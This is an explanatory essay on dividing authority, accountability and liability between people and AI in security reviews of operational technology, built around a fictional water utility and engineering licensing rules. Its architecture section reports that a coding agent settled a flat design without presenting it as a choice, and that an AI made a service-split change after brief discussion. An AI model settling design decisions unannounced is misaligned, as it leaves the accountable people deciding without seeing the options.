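# Who decides when AI gives the analysis: responsibility for system architecture, risk acceptance and operational authority

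## What is being divided, and between whom?

Organisations that run power grids, factories, hospitals and water supplies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to examine the systems they depend on. An AI system can read network diagrams and settings, look for weaknesses, estimate how much harm each might do and propose changes. AI analysis is the output of this work, and consists of findings, estimates, options or recommendations for someone else to decide on. The question of who should decide is partly an old one in engineering and management, because the person who understands a machine best has rarely been the person accountable for it. AI makes the question more pressing because an AI system cannot hold a professional licence or be sued for its advice.

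Consider a fictional water utility with quite ordinary equipment. Small industrial computers (programmable logic controllers) open valves, run pumps and dose chlorine, and staff watch and adjust them from a supervisory server at the treatment works. Engineers call all of this operational technology: computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The office computers share the same network. Outside technicians and on-call staff log in remotely, because several pumping stations have nobody on site at night. The utility gives an AI system its network diagrams, equipment list, settings and logs, and asks for a security review. Three recommendations come back:

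1. Split the network, so that the controllers sit in a zone of their own and all traffic from the office passes through one guarded connection. The work would take about nine months.
2. Postpone a patch to the supervisory server for 90 days, until a planned shutdown. The patch closes a known security hole, but the supplier has not tested it with the utility's version of the control software, and a failed installation could leave staff unable to see the plant.
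3. Cut remote access automatically whenever an intrusion alarm fires, without waiting for a person.

The three are different decisions, although they look alike on paper and a busy manager could approve them all with one signature. Splitting the network is an architecture decision. Architecture means the structural choices about a system that are hard to change later, such as its components, connections and trust boundaries (the points where one part stops accepting another's traffic without checking it). The utility will probably keep the new layout for a decade or more. The split also requires security policy, because somebody has to write the rules on who and what may cross the guarded connection.

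Postponing the patch is a risk acceptance, which is a formal decision to operate despite a stated residual risk (the risk that remains after the chosen protections are in place). For 90 days the utility would supply water with a publicly known vulnerability in its server. Installing the patch at once would mean accepting a different risk, that control room operators could lose their view of the water system. Someone therefore has to choose which risk the utility will carry.

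The third recommendation concerns operational authority, the right to change, stop, restart or disconnect a running system. If the utility adopts it, software will disconnect people from the plant without anyone approving it at the time. The disconnection will be a pre-authorised action, because a named person will have approved the conditions and limits under which the software may act alone weeks or months earlier. In approving them, that person accepts that a false alarm could shut an on-call engineer out of an unstaffed pumping station.

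The threat in the example is real. In July 2026, attackers targeted more than 100 internet-exposed US water systems, according to US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) figures reported in *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (Abdullahi, 2026). They got in through the controllers and disrupted some operations. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports that suspicion fell on groups linked to Iran, and that support grew for stricter oversight of utilities and more funding for them.

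The AI reviewer is plausible too. The evaluation group METR measures a task's difficulty by how long human testers take to finish it. Its original chart showed the length of task that leading AI models could complete doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and found some abilities still growing exponentially. Models do less well where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America reported that AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful. A review of a control network involves both questions a test can settle, such as whether a firewall blocks a given connection, and questions of judgment, such as whether 90 days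 is a tolerable wait.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

People use "responsible" for several relations that need separate names. Authority is the recognised right to make a decision or order an action. Accountability is a person's or organisation's duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Task responsibility is the narrower duty to do a particular piece of work properly. Legal liability is exposure to what a court or regulator can impose afterwards, such as damages or a fine.

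For the postponed patch, all four could fall to different parties. A security analyst has the task of running the AI review, checking that the hole exists in the installed version, and writing up the case for delay. The operations director, not the analyst, has the right to decide and signs the decision. If an intruder uses the hole on day 60, the general manager has to explain what happened to the board and the public, perhaps without having read the analysis. If customers sue, they will probably sue the utility as a legal body, which may then try to recover some of the money from the supplier under their contract. Another utility might divide these roles differently, and a full allocation would also have to cover the other two recommendations. A sentence such as "the security team is responsible for patching" does not specify who holds each role.

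Ability is also distinct from authority, though discussions of AI often confuse the two. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), most of them from the oil company ExxonMobil's engineering arm, point out that organisations routinely make this distinction for people, since an employee may be able to do a job and still need approval first. They propose the same for AI agents (AI systems that plan and take actions with software tools), with one five-step scale for what an agent can do and another for what the organisation permits it to do. The agent's ability is the upper limit on its permission. Reviewers then consider the possible impact of the agent's actions, whether staff can undo them and who will answer for them, and lower the permission until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at the lowest step, the organisation should redesign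 the application before deploying it. Under this scheme, an agent should never have more freedom than the organisation is prepared to account for, and the organisation remains accountable when it delegates operational authority to an agent.

The support for this scheme is thin. It comes from one company's practice, with one worked example, a data-engineering agent that the company held below its assessed ability. The distinction doesn't depend on that example. In the water case, the AI system may well read firewall logs better than anyone in the building, but the operations director would still have to sign.

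In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that a person can intervene in an AI system's work only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to do something about it. They warn against arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. Suppose the utility tells its night operator to "oversee" the automatic cut, but only the security team's day shift can restore the connection. The operator would very likely take some of the blame for a harmful cut, despite having no authority to reverse it.

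### Four stages, each automated to its own degree

Breaking the work into steps helps to show where advice stops and decision begins. The usual scheme comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which was meant to provide an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It distinguishes four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage a little, a lot or not at all, independently of the others. The three recommendations differ considerably in how far each stage is automated.

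| Stage | Splitting the network | Postponing the patch | Cutting remote access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Software collects settings and traffic logs | Software matches the installed version against published security holes | Sensors record traffic continuously |
| Analysing it | AI maps which machines exchange data | AI estimates the odds of an attack and of a failed installation | Detection software classifies traffic as normal or hostile |
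| Choosing an action | AI suggests a layout, and a person decides | AI suggests a delay, and a person decides | A rule approved in advance fixes the response |
| Carrying it out | Technicians rewire and test for months | Staff keep running the old version | Software closes the connection in seconds |

The postponement in the last cell for the patch needs no action, so it takes effect even if nobody reads the recommendation. The utility would then be carrying a risk that nobody had accepted.

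Parasuraman and his co-authors give a ten-level scale for the choosing stage. At level one the computer offers no help. At level two it offers a complete set of options, at three it narrows them to a few, and at four it suggests one. At level five it carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At six the person has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead, and at seven the computer acts and then informs the person. At level ten it decides and acts without involving people at all.

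AI analysis covers the first two stages and part of the third, ending at the suggestion. At level five a person still decides, and a machine then does the work. At level six silence counts as consent, so an operator who is busy with a burst main has in effect agreed to whatever was on the screen. The automatic cut is at level seven.

CISA and partner agencies from Australia, Britain, Germany and elsewhere make a similar distinction in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). When an AI system only recommends, the agencies advise owners to feed its recommendations into their existing change management process, where changes are reviewed and approved before they are made. They urge caution with AI that acts directly on the controls, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Zheng and colleagues also consider whether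 anyone can undo the action. In their example, a coding agent's changes to a software repository are reversible, but an agent's commands to a chemical process are not. Cutting remote access is only partly reversible, because staff can quickly reopen the connection but can't recover the time when nobody could reach a failing pump.

Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with the human-factors researcher David Kaber that the four-stage model and others like it may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, which leaves a "frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and observation. This is a good reason not to use the table to predict how the utility's staff will perform, but a weaker reason not to use the stages to describe who or what does each part of the work.

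### How a recommendation can settle the choice

The stages affect one another. Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". An analyst who used to search logs and draw up her own list of remedies now receives a finished list and marks each item yes or no. She still nominally controls the third stage, but her options were fixed in the second.

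For the automatic cut, the AI system assumed that remote access would continue and proposed a way to shut it off in an emergency. It did not suggest permanently removing the controllers from the internet, which CISA was urging water utilities to do "as soon as possible" in the alert carried by Water Online's *CISA Urges Water And Wastewater Systems Sector To Protect OT*. It also did not mention sending plant data one way to a separate copy for the outside technicians to read. Options were missing for the patch too. Staff could try it on a spare server for a week, or disconnect the supervisory server from the office network until the shutdown. These options never came up at the utility, so nobody there rejected them, but the minutes of the meeting will still show a human decision.

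Estimates can also narrow a choice. Whether a 90-day delay looks sensible depends on how bad an intrusion seems compared with a day of being unable to monitor the plant. That comparison involves a value judgment about the public's water, which may go unnoticed inside a risk score. The recommendations also depend on each other. The delay looks safer if the network is already split, but the split takes nine months and the vulnerability stays open for the first three. A manager who approves the items one at a time could easily miss that.

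All of this can happen even if every finding on the list is true. Zheng and colleagues make the related point that flawed output from a purely advisory agent can degrade human decisions, even though the agent itself takes no action. Automation bias, people's tendency to follow automated advice or overlook what it omits, makes the problem worse.

One older experiment gives some reason to doubt the obvious remedy of having staff and machine draw up the options together. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people worked on a simulated control task at various levels of automation, and the experiment treated generating options and selecting among them as separate functions. Performance was significantly worse when person and system generated options jointly than when either did so alone. This may not carry over to a security review, because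 the sample was small and the task was a fast-moving simulation, whereas a review leaves days to compare two lists. The result does suggest testing joint generation before relying on it.

### The parties

Seven parties have a part in the water case, and each knows or controls something the others don't. The AI developer trained the model and knows its general failings, but has never seen the plant. The supplier sells the supervisory software and writes its patches, so it is well placed to find out whether this patch works with this version. Suppliers increasingly build AI into their own products as well, and CISA and its partners advise buyers to get contract terms that disclose the AI features, warn of any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and let the operator switch those features off. (A system integrator, the firm that connects everyone's equipment, often stands between supplier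 and buyer.)

The owner is the utility itself, whether a town department or a company. Within the utility, the engineer designs the network and can say whether the split would break something. The operator works at the control desk and will be the first person affected by the automatic cut. Official documents often use "owners and operators" for the whole organisation, but in the water case "operator" means the person at the desk. The executive, such as the general manager or the chief information security officer, controls the budget and can commit the organisation. The regulator is outside the utility; it sets requirements and can penalise the utility, but does not choose its firewalls.

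The CISA guidance advises owners to define these roles clearly with manufacturers, suppliers and integrators, partly to avoid confusion over responsibility after an incident. It also states that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning physical safety around the equipment. This rules out blaming the software, but it doesn't specify who is responsible among the developer's staff, the supplier's staff and the four or five people at the utility who were involved in the decision. Because the guidance is voluntary, a utility can operate for years without naming that person.

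## Who should decide the architecture and the security policy?

Whoever can commit the utility for a decade should decide on the network split, and in practice that is the general manager. The split will cost money and slow down some repairs, but it will make an intruder in the office network less likely to reach the chlorine pumps. The manager, unlike the network engineer or the AI system, has the authority to accept that trade for the utility. Making a good proposal doesn't give the AI system that authority. A manager who ignored the engineer's warning that the split would break something would still be taking a large risk.

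Most practitioners whom researchers have asked agree that people should decide the architecture and the security policy. It is harder to say how much is left for the manager to decide once the AI has made its proposal. That depends on what an architecture decision consists of.

### The parts of an architecture decision

Software architects often write their decisions down in an architecture decision record (ADR), a short text file that the team stores alongside the code. As van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls (2026) recount in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*, Nygard introduced the format in 2011. It became popular because it takes little effort, though it copes less well with complicated decisions than some fuller templates do. *Bridging Requirements and Architecture* (2026) lists what an architecture decision should identify: the relevant requirements, the alternatives, the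 assumptions, the expected consequences and the reason for the choice. For the water utility, the record might look like this:

| Part | Entry for the network split | What AI can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Intruders in the office must not reach the controllers; on-call staff must reach every pumping station at night | Collects requirements from documents and flags conflicts |
| Options | A separate zone; no remote access at all; a one-way copy of plant data for outside technicians | Proposes a list |
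| Assumptions | The supplier's software works across the guarded connection | Points out assumptions that nobody has stated |
| Consequences | Less exposure, slower repairs, nine months of work | Estimates each one |
| Decision and reason | A separate zone, because staff need remote access for night repairs | Drafts the text |

AI has a part in every row. Practitioners told van Heesch and colleagues that drafting decision records was among their most common and least controversial uses of it. The records now also help coding agents, which retain nothing between sessions and can read the files to catch up. One practitioner asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, whether a component should become a separate service. Claude said it should, and made the change after a little discussion.

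The last row is difficult because an AI system can write a fluent reason for any of the three options, and a reader of the finished record can't tell whether the manager agreed with that reason or just left the AI's text in.

AI can also check later whether a system still follows its recorded decisions. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) found strong accuracy for decisions that are explicit and visible in the code, but weaker accuracy for those that depend on how the organisation has deployed the system or on knowledge that only its staff have. The network split is largely the second kind of decision, since much of it consists of firewall settings, cabling and an understanding of who needs to reach what.

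### How good is the advice?

Researchers have only recently begun to test AI systematically on architecture. *ArchBench* (2026), which appeared in March, found no standardised evaluation of such work. *SAKE* (Santilli, Daghero and Moghaddam, 2026) has since assembled 2,154 multiple-choice questions on architectural knowledge. A good score on these questions would show that a model knows the trade-offs in general, but not that it knows which one suits a particular waterworks.

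A closer test has AI repeat decisions that real teams have already made. *Capturing Design Intent Before The Code* (2026) did this with ten of the 59 decision records in Semantic Kernel, an open-source software project. The AI received a brief for each decision and produced its own choice and alternatives. None of its alternatives was close enough in wording to the originals to count as a match. Wording is a crude measure because two people can describe the same option quite differently. An option that differs from the originals may also be just as good. Still, a manager who sees only the AI's list should not assume it contains what her own engineers would have suggested.

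In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026), a Siemens researcher tested what an agent does when nobody mentions architecture. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built a small task-management program in six trials. In three, it received only the required functions. In the other three, it also received a prose description of the intended architecture, in which separate services communicate only through a shared message channel. The agent delivered every required function in all six trials, but an AI judge gave the unguided programs an average of 5.08 out of 10 and the guided ones 8.42. Canedo writes that the agent "invents no architecture" without guidance and instead builds a flat program around a shared data store.

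The gap overstates how much worse the unguided agent's code was, because two of the judge's four scores measured how well the code matched a specification that agent had never seen. The score for code quality, which depends less on the specification, fell only from 9.00 to 7.33, and a flat design may have been sensible for such a small program. But a flat design is still an architecture, and the agent chose it without presenting it as a choice.

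Evidence from larger bodies of code is mixed. *AI-Generated Smells* (2026) found that more capable models wrote increasingly bloated code with more dependencies between its parts. But Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, report that *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) found no change in the number of architectural smells in Java projects that had adopted coding agents. Architectural smells are warning signs in a program's structure, such as modules that depend on each other in a circle. Both results could be right, since people on real projects can reject or rework what an agent produces.

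Tests of security advice mostly concern threat modelling, in which an analyst uses a diagram of a system's parts and data flows to list the ways an attacker could do harm. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) compared their own AI tool, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, with Microsoft's conventional Threat Modeling Tool on two deliberately vulnerable applications. The threats listed by the AI tool covered 65 of the 70 known vulnerabilities, and those listed by Microsoft's tool covered 39. Ten of the 70 were in an AI customer-support feature, where Microsoft's tool found nothing. The AI tool still had a clear lead on the other 60, covering 55 against 39 for Microsoft's tool.

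The 65 comes from the AI tool's best configuration, which for the larger application merged the results of two prompts. Adamov and colleagues did not count false alarms, reasoning that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching vulnerability. That is fair for a benchmark, but it doesn't show how many hours the utility's analyst would spend on threats that don't matter to her plant.

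AI does worse than human experts at identifying security threats. Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, compared 56 threat models from six AI tools with lists by novices and experts. The tools performed poorly overall, particularly on expert-level threats. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested AI models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models found some plausible threats missing from the reference list, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of the experts' work. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested eight language models in 52 configurations on threats to 5G mobile networks. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were "neither consistent nor sufficient" for reliable work.

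These results are compatible, because a long list can include nearly every existing weakness and still miss much of what an expert would have raised. Several of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones very probably do better, so the low scores are not a good reason to keep AI out of security analysis. Even with a complete list of threats, the utility would still have to decide which ones to spend money on.

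### Drafting, setting and enforcing a security policy

Once the utility has chosen the split, somebody has to write the rules for the guarded connection. One rule might let outside technicians connect to a pumping station's controller only during an approved repair. Drafting this rule means proposing the words, which AI can do in minutes from the access logs. Setting it means adopting it with the authority to bind staff and technicians. Enforcing it means blocking the connections that break it, which firewalls have done automatically for decades. A utility can leave enforcement to a machine without giving up any authority over what the rule says.

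The head of security is the natural person to set the rule. She should probably get the operations director's agreement, because a badly written rule could keep a technician away from a failing pump.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) builds a similar separation into a design for organisations that let AI agents act. One layer of software proposes an action, another checks it against policy and decides whether to permit it, and a third issues an authorisation. An enforcement point verifies the authorisation before the action is carried out. The model is conceptual, and Goujon reports no measurements. Even if it works as intended, it guarantees only that each action carries a valid authorisation, so a bad rule would still lead it to authorise bad actions.

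Much can go wrong between setting a security policy and enforcing it. A firewall can't directly apply a phrase like "an approved repair", so someone must translate it into addresses, hours and a link to the repair log, and decide what happens when a job overruns at night. If AI does the translation, it will fill those gaps itself, and the firewall may then enforce a different rule from the one the head of security approved. She should approve the translated version, or at least watch someone test it on a few awkward cases.

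### What developers want to keep for themselves

For *What Should I Do?*, Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026) invited 8,000 Microsoft developers in 2025 to describe where they wanted AI in their work and where they did not. They received 1,193 responses (14.9%) and turned the 860 valid ones into 35 guidelines. A year later, they asked a new group to rate the guidelines. They invited 4,000 developers at Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, received 332 responses (8.3%) and kept 217. Another 41 responses came from the drug company Pfizer, for a total of 258. The Pfizer group has no response rate because an engineering leader there shared the survey informally.

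Four of the guidelines directly concern architecture and security policy. The percentages exclude "unsure" answers, and each guideline was shown only to people who had recently done the kind of work it covers.

| Guideline, in short | Applies to my work | I want to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI to explore design options and their trade-offs, and keep a trail of how decisions came about | 95% | 95% |
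| Prohibit AI from making or finalising consequential design and planning decisions | 92% | 84% |
| Prohibit AI from making or finalising security-critical and performance-critical decisions | 91% | 84% |
| Prohibit AI from certifying the correctness or quality of its own output | 91% | 83% |

So developers were keener to get options from AI than to bar it from choosing among them, and about one in six of those with a view did not want AI barred from making design decisions. One Microsoft developer wrote that AI could make logistical decisions "much better", and that he or she now excelled at the creative side of the work. Another expected people to fall behind with reviewing, and wanted the effort to go into automated tests to act as gatekeepers.

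The sample is narrow, since only Pfizer took part out of five other companies that Choudhuri and colleagues approached. People with strong opinions about AI may also have been more likely to reply. A more basic limit is that the survey recorded what respondents endorsed without measuring whether designs turn out better, or systems safer, when a person makes the final choice. The respondents also had a stake in the answer, since they were in effect choosing which parts of their jobs to keep. In *Bridging Requirements and Architecture*, practitioners who had tried an AI design tool conceded that architects often prefer their own solutions to the tool's.

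The guideline against self-certification has an argument behind it that does not depend on a vote. Some developers already have one AI agent review another's work, and a respondent at Pfizer picks the reviewer from a different family of models. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains why that choice matters. If the builder's errors and the reviewer's oversights were unrelated, the share of flaws that escape both would be the product of their two failure rates. In general there is a further term:

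escape rate = (average error rate × average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the builder tends to err on the same tasks where the reviewer tends to miss errors. Suppose that half of the utility's firewall rules are easy and half are hard. The builder gets every easy rule right and 20% of the hard ones wrong. The reviewer would catch any error in an easy rule but misses 20% of the errors in hard ones. Each fails 10% of the time on average, and multiplying those averages suggests that 1% of all rules will be wrong and get past the reviewer. The true figure is 2%, because the errors that get past the reviewer affect 4% of the hard rules and none of the easy ones.

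Two agents running on the same model probably share more weak spots than this, and even models from rival companies were trained on much of the same public data. Ghanem calls it a hypothesis that AI builders, defenders and testers all fail together, because nobody has measured it across the three roles. He also doesn't think the second opinion must always come from a person, since conventional analysis tools and mathematical proofs can catch the classes of error they cover. But they all check a system against a specification, so they will pass a firewall that correctly applies the wrong rule. He therefore reserves authority over the specification for people.

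### Deciding which choices need a person's full attention

In July 2026 van Heesch and colleagues held a 90-minute discussion with 22 participants at EuroPLoP, a software design conference in Germany, and asked, among other things, how they decide when to trust AI. The group broadly agreed that people should make the architectural decisions, remain accountable and write the rules that AI must follow. One participant's organisation has a short, precise rules document that only people may edit. Human developers must follow it as well as the AI.

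For everything else, the group relied on criticality, which one participant described as uncertainty combined with the cost of change. When both are low, several participants would accept a proposal they did not fully understand. The network split is critical by this test because the utility can't cheaply reverse it and can't be sure how the old controllers will behave behind a new firewall.

The test suits architecture better than security policy. Someone can change a firewall rule in a minute, and its effect may be well understood, but a wrong rule could let an intruder change the chlorine dose that afternoon. Participants also mentioned the "blast radius" of a mistake but left it out of their final definition. For security rules, Ghanem's longer list is safer. It treats consequence and reversibility as separate criteria and also includes the time available, how easily someone can verify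 the result, and exposure to attackers.

This was a small group from one conference community. Of the 18 who returned a questionnaire, 12 held academic posts and only five rated themselves proficient or expert in architecture. Their agreement is a useful record of how thoughtful people in the field see the matter in 2026. It is weaker evidence than the developer survey that their division of labour produces good systems, and that survey did not test the question either.

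### Does whoever builds the harness make the architecture?

Participants in the discussion used the word "harness" for everything around an AI model that steers and checks it: the instructions, the background files, the company's standards and the automated tests. People with no software training now describe an application in a sentence or two and let an agent build it, with no architecture step. One participant argued that the architecture then comes from the harness, so "whoever did the harness, did the architecture". This claim complicates the idea of a human-only rules document.

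*Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) identifies five ways in which structure gets settled without review: the choice of AI model, the way an agent divides up a task, its default settings, the templates it starts from and the protocols through which it connects to other software. The researchers had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot from three different prompts. The first asked for answers from a list of common questions and produced 141 lines of code. The second asked for answers in a fixed data format and produced 472. The third gave the chatbot three tools and produced 827, including a database that the prompt had not requested. A person who approved the third prompt would therefore have acquired a database without deciding to have one. Some growth was inevitable because the prompts asked for different things, and Konrad and colleagues offer the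 exercise only as an illustration.

Canedo's experiment supports the same conclusion, since the message channel appeared only when the instructions described it. The form of the instructions also mattered. The weakest model he tested implemented 33% of the required functions from a prose specification, but all of them when he gave it the same content written as typed code interfaces. Whoever writes the harness can therefore change what gets built without changing the requirements.

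The claim is weaker for systems that already exist. Ghimire and Damian examined the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in 3,346 open-source projects. They found 184 rules about which parts of a program may depend on which, and compared them with the code. They confirmed that the code already violated 33 of these rules (18%) when they were written, and nearly all of these violations persisted. One file banned a library from business code that already used it in 107 places. The violating code was mostly older than the instructions, and most of the broken rules came from changes that showed no trace of an agent. Ghimire and Damian conclude that such rules often describe the architecture a team wants rather than the one it has.

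Writing a rule into the harness does not by itself make the architecture, because old code stays as it is until someone pays to change it. Agents did not clearly ignore the rules. New violations appeared in 0.29% of agent-assisted changes and 0.16% of others, but the difference rests on 14 cases and could be chance. The claim that writing the rules makes the architecture fits a new application built from a template fairly well, but it fits a waterworks with twenty-year-old controllers much less well, because most of the architecture there existed before anyone wrote a prompt.

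Even at the waterworks, though, the harness can determine which decisions are left to people. If the analyst instructed the AI reviewer to assume that remote access would continue, she was the one who ruled out taking the controllers off the internet. Anyone who edits such instructions should either have the authority to make the decisions involved or get approval from someone who does. Approval alone won't catch every problem because, as participants told van Heesch and colleagues, nobody yet knows how to assess the quality of a harness except by looking at its output.

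### Losing track of the system

The utility may want to connect a new pumping station in three years, and the manager and her engineer will decide that well only if they still understand the network. The focus group feared that this understanding would fade, and called the loss cognitive debt, by analogy with the technical debt that programmers accumulate when they take shortcuts. Van Heesch and colleagues describe three ways it could build up. People accept a proposal because it looks plausible and the possible damage seems small. They think about a proposal too briefly to remember it. Or an agent asks for permission so often that they start clicking yes as they would on a cookie banner, which the researchers call "fly-by approval". An engineer who approves forty firewall rules in an afternoon has formally decided on each one, but may be unable to explain any of them a year later.

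This is informed opinion, since the group did not measure what architects remember with and without AI. Its members disagreed about how much to worry. Some avoid AI for certain tasks to keep their skills up, while others see no point in doing by hand what a machine can do. One participant argued that an architect need not know the inside of a component if it is well contained and its behaviour can be measured from outside. That is a fair argument for a chlorine controller, whose output staff can test with a water sample. It is less convincing for the network split, where someone has to understand the connections between components.

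A decision record helps, but if AI wrote the reasons and the manager only skimmed them, she will have to learn them later like any newcomer. The person who decides could instead write the reason in their own words, which would take perhaps ten minutes per decision. This is untested but seems worth trying.

The problem is worse for larger systems. The focus group insisted that a human must always be accountable, but doubted that anyone would accept a single person answering for a huge system run largely by AI. Participants suggested that either the company supplying the AI should pay for the damage or the owner should employ enough people to oversee the system properly. One engineer can probably still understand a town's waterworks, but the owner of a national power grid would have to divide responsibility for the architecture among several named people and name one more to decide how the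 parts connect.

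## What does an engineer's signature on AI-assisted work mean?

Licensed professional engineers have long taken responsibility for the design of bridges and treatment works by signing the drawings and adding a seal, a stamp with their name and licence number. An engineer who seals the drawings vouches for having done the work or supervised it.

Each US state issues its own engineering licences, and many draw on a template, the *Model Law* (2023) of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, whose members are the state and territorial licensing boards. Under the template, only an individual can be a professional engineer, so an AI system cannot be one. Engineers may seal only work that they prepared or had in responsible charge, meaning "direct control and personal supervision" of it.

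States define that phrase differently. The Alabama Administrative Code's definition adds legal responsibility for the work. The Washington Administrative Code's *Providing direct supervision* requires control over the decisions on which the findings, analyses and judgments rest, which is useful wording when software has produced the analysis. North Carolina requires more of its engineers, who must have full professional knowledge of the work and be able to answer questions about the decisions in it. They also have the burden of showing that they accepted responsibility, which includes keeping the calculations and drawings, as NC Construction News' *Law* explains.

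An engineer who seals work they didn't supervise can lose their licence. The NCEES template also lets a board reprimand, fine or suspend the engineer or put them on probation, and each day of a continuing violation may count as a separate offence. The board doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed. Working for a firm is no defence, and the firm remains responsible too.

### The case of Engineer A

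The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership body, publishes opinions on described cases. The board can't take away a licence, but its reasoning shows how the profession interprets its own rules. NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, which the society's magazine reprinted in 2025, concerns Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer who was strong technically but less confident as a writer. Engineer A had relied on a mentor to review drafts, and the mentor had just retired.

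A client wanted Engineer A to prepare a report on a groundwater contaminant, including an analysis of monitoring data from a site that Engineer A had observed for over a year. The client also wanted plans and specifications for changes to the groundwater infrastructure there. Engineer A gave the client's information to AI software for both jobs without telling the client.

For the report, Engineer A refined the prompts, checked key facts against journal articles, searched for copied phrases and made small edits. The plans came from a drafting tool that was new to the market and to Engineer A, who gave them a cursory review and made some adjustments for site conditions. The client found the report satisfactory, though it read as if two people had written it. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

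The board answered three questions:

| Question | Answer | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Was it ethical to use AI for the report? | Partly | Engineer A knew the subject and checked the text thoroughly, but shared the client's data without permission and left out technical citations |
| Was it ethical to use AI for the design? | The tool was acceptable, but Engineer A's use of it was not | Engineer A sealed the plans without keeping responsible charge of the tool and its output |
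| Did Engineer A have to tell the client? | No, unless the contract required it | No universal guideline demands disclosure, though openness is good practice when AI plays a large part |

The third answer fits poorly with the board's own discussion, where the board held that AI had shaped both documents enough to warrant disclosure under the duty to give credit. An engineer who wants to be safe should probably disclose the use of AI.

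Whether a firm discloses a client's data by uploading it to an AI tool depends on where the software runs and what its provider keeps. The board reasoned that uploading the data to an "open-source" AI interface amounted to putting it in the public domain, but a firm can run an open-source model on its own computers and disclose nothing. The water utility's network diagrams would help an attacker, so these two points are worth settling before anyone uploads a file.

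The difference between the report and the plans is subtle, because in both jobs Engineer A reviewed a draft produced by software. According to NSPE's *Responsible Charge*, the engineer must take part from conception to completion, and reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them is not enough. But for the report, Engineer A steered the drafting and then verified the result, much as one would with an intern's draft. The board used the same comparison to describe good practice: the engineer sets the guidelines and constraints, challenges what comes back, and accepts it only after understanding it. Engineer A skipped those steps for the plans, so sealing them would have been improper even if the dimensions had lined up.

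### When the engineer cannot reproduce the analysis

Engineer A could have written the report unaided, given more time. It is less clear what a seal can mean when the AI has done work the engineer could not do.

Suppose the water utility's network engineer is licensed and intends to seal the drawings for the network split. The AI has read six months of traffic logs and reports that 38 connections between the office and the controllers are necessary. It also estimates that the split would cut by 80% the chance of an intruder reaching the chlorine pumps. The engineer can check the 38 connections with an ordinary log search and a few phone calls, but she has no way to derive the 80% figure.

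Licensing bodies have set different tests for this. The sources are the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024), the North Carolina licensing board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and a position statement that NCEES adopted in August 2025. The last column is an interpretation, because none of the three documents discusses such an estimate.

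| Body | What it asks of the engineer | Could she rely on the 80%? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Review the output for completeness, accuracy and consistency with accepted engineering principles | Perhaps, if accepted principles support it |
| NCEES | Check independently; results should be verifiable, with methods, data sources and assumptions documented | Only if she can set out and test what the estimate rests on |
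| North Carolina | Be capable of reproducing the output independently of any AI program | No |

The NCEES statement is advice to the boards and their licensees. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to its engineers in January 2026, noting in a cover letter that Idaho had not made it a law or rule (*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*, 2026). The differences between boards matter because many engineers work under several of them. Ohio has about 30,000 registered engineers and surveyors, and roughly half live outside the state, according to the head of its board in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2025).

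North Carolina presumably expects engineers to reproduce a chatbot's engineering result, not its exact text. Even so, its test limits AI to analysis the engineer could have done herself, though AI may save her time. That rule is safe while AI analysis is unreliable, but it would exclude useful work if AI becomes much better than engineers at some kinds of analysis.

Engineers have relied for decades on calculations they did not do by hand. Around 1990, NSPE's ethics board accepted that engineers could seal computer-aided designs, but warned that they might use the software as a "crutch or substitute for judgement". It later found that an engineer had acted unethically by offering design services in a field where he had no experience, after buying a CD-ROM that promised to let anyone design a highway by pointing and clicking. In both cases the board considered whether the engineer was competent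 to judge the result, and did not require him to redo the calculations.

AI is harder to check than that older software. A program that models water pressure uses published equations and gives the same answer each time, and an engineer can check its result for a single pipe by hand. An AI system may propose a different layout when she asks again, and nobody can look up the equation behind it. Several people interviewed for the ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) compared AI to structural or hydraulic software. They are right about who remains responsible, but the comparison makes checking sound easier than it is.

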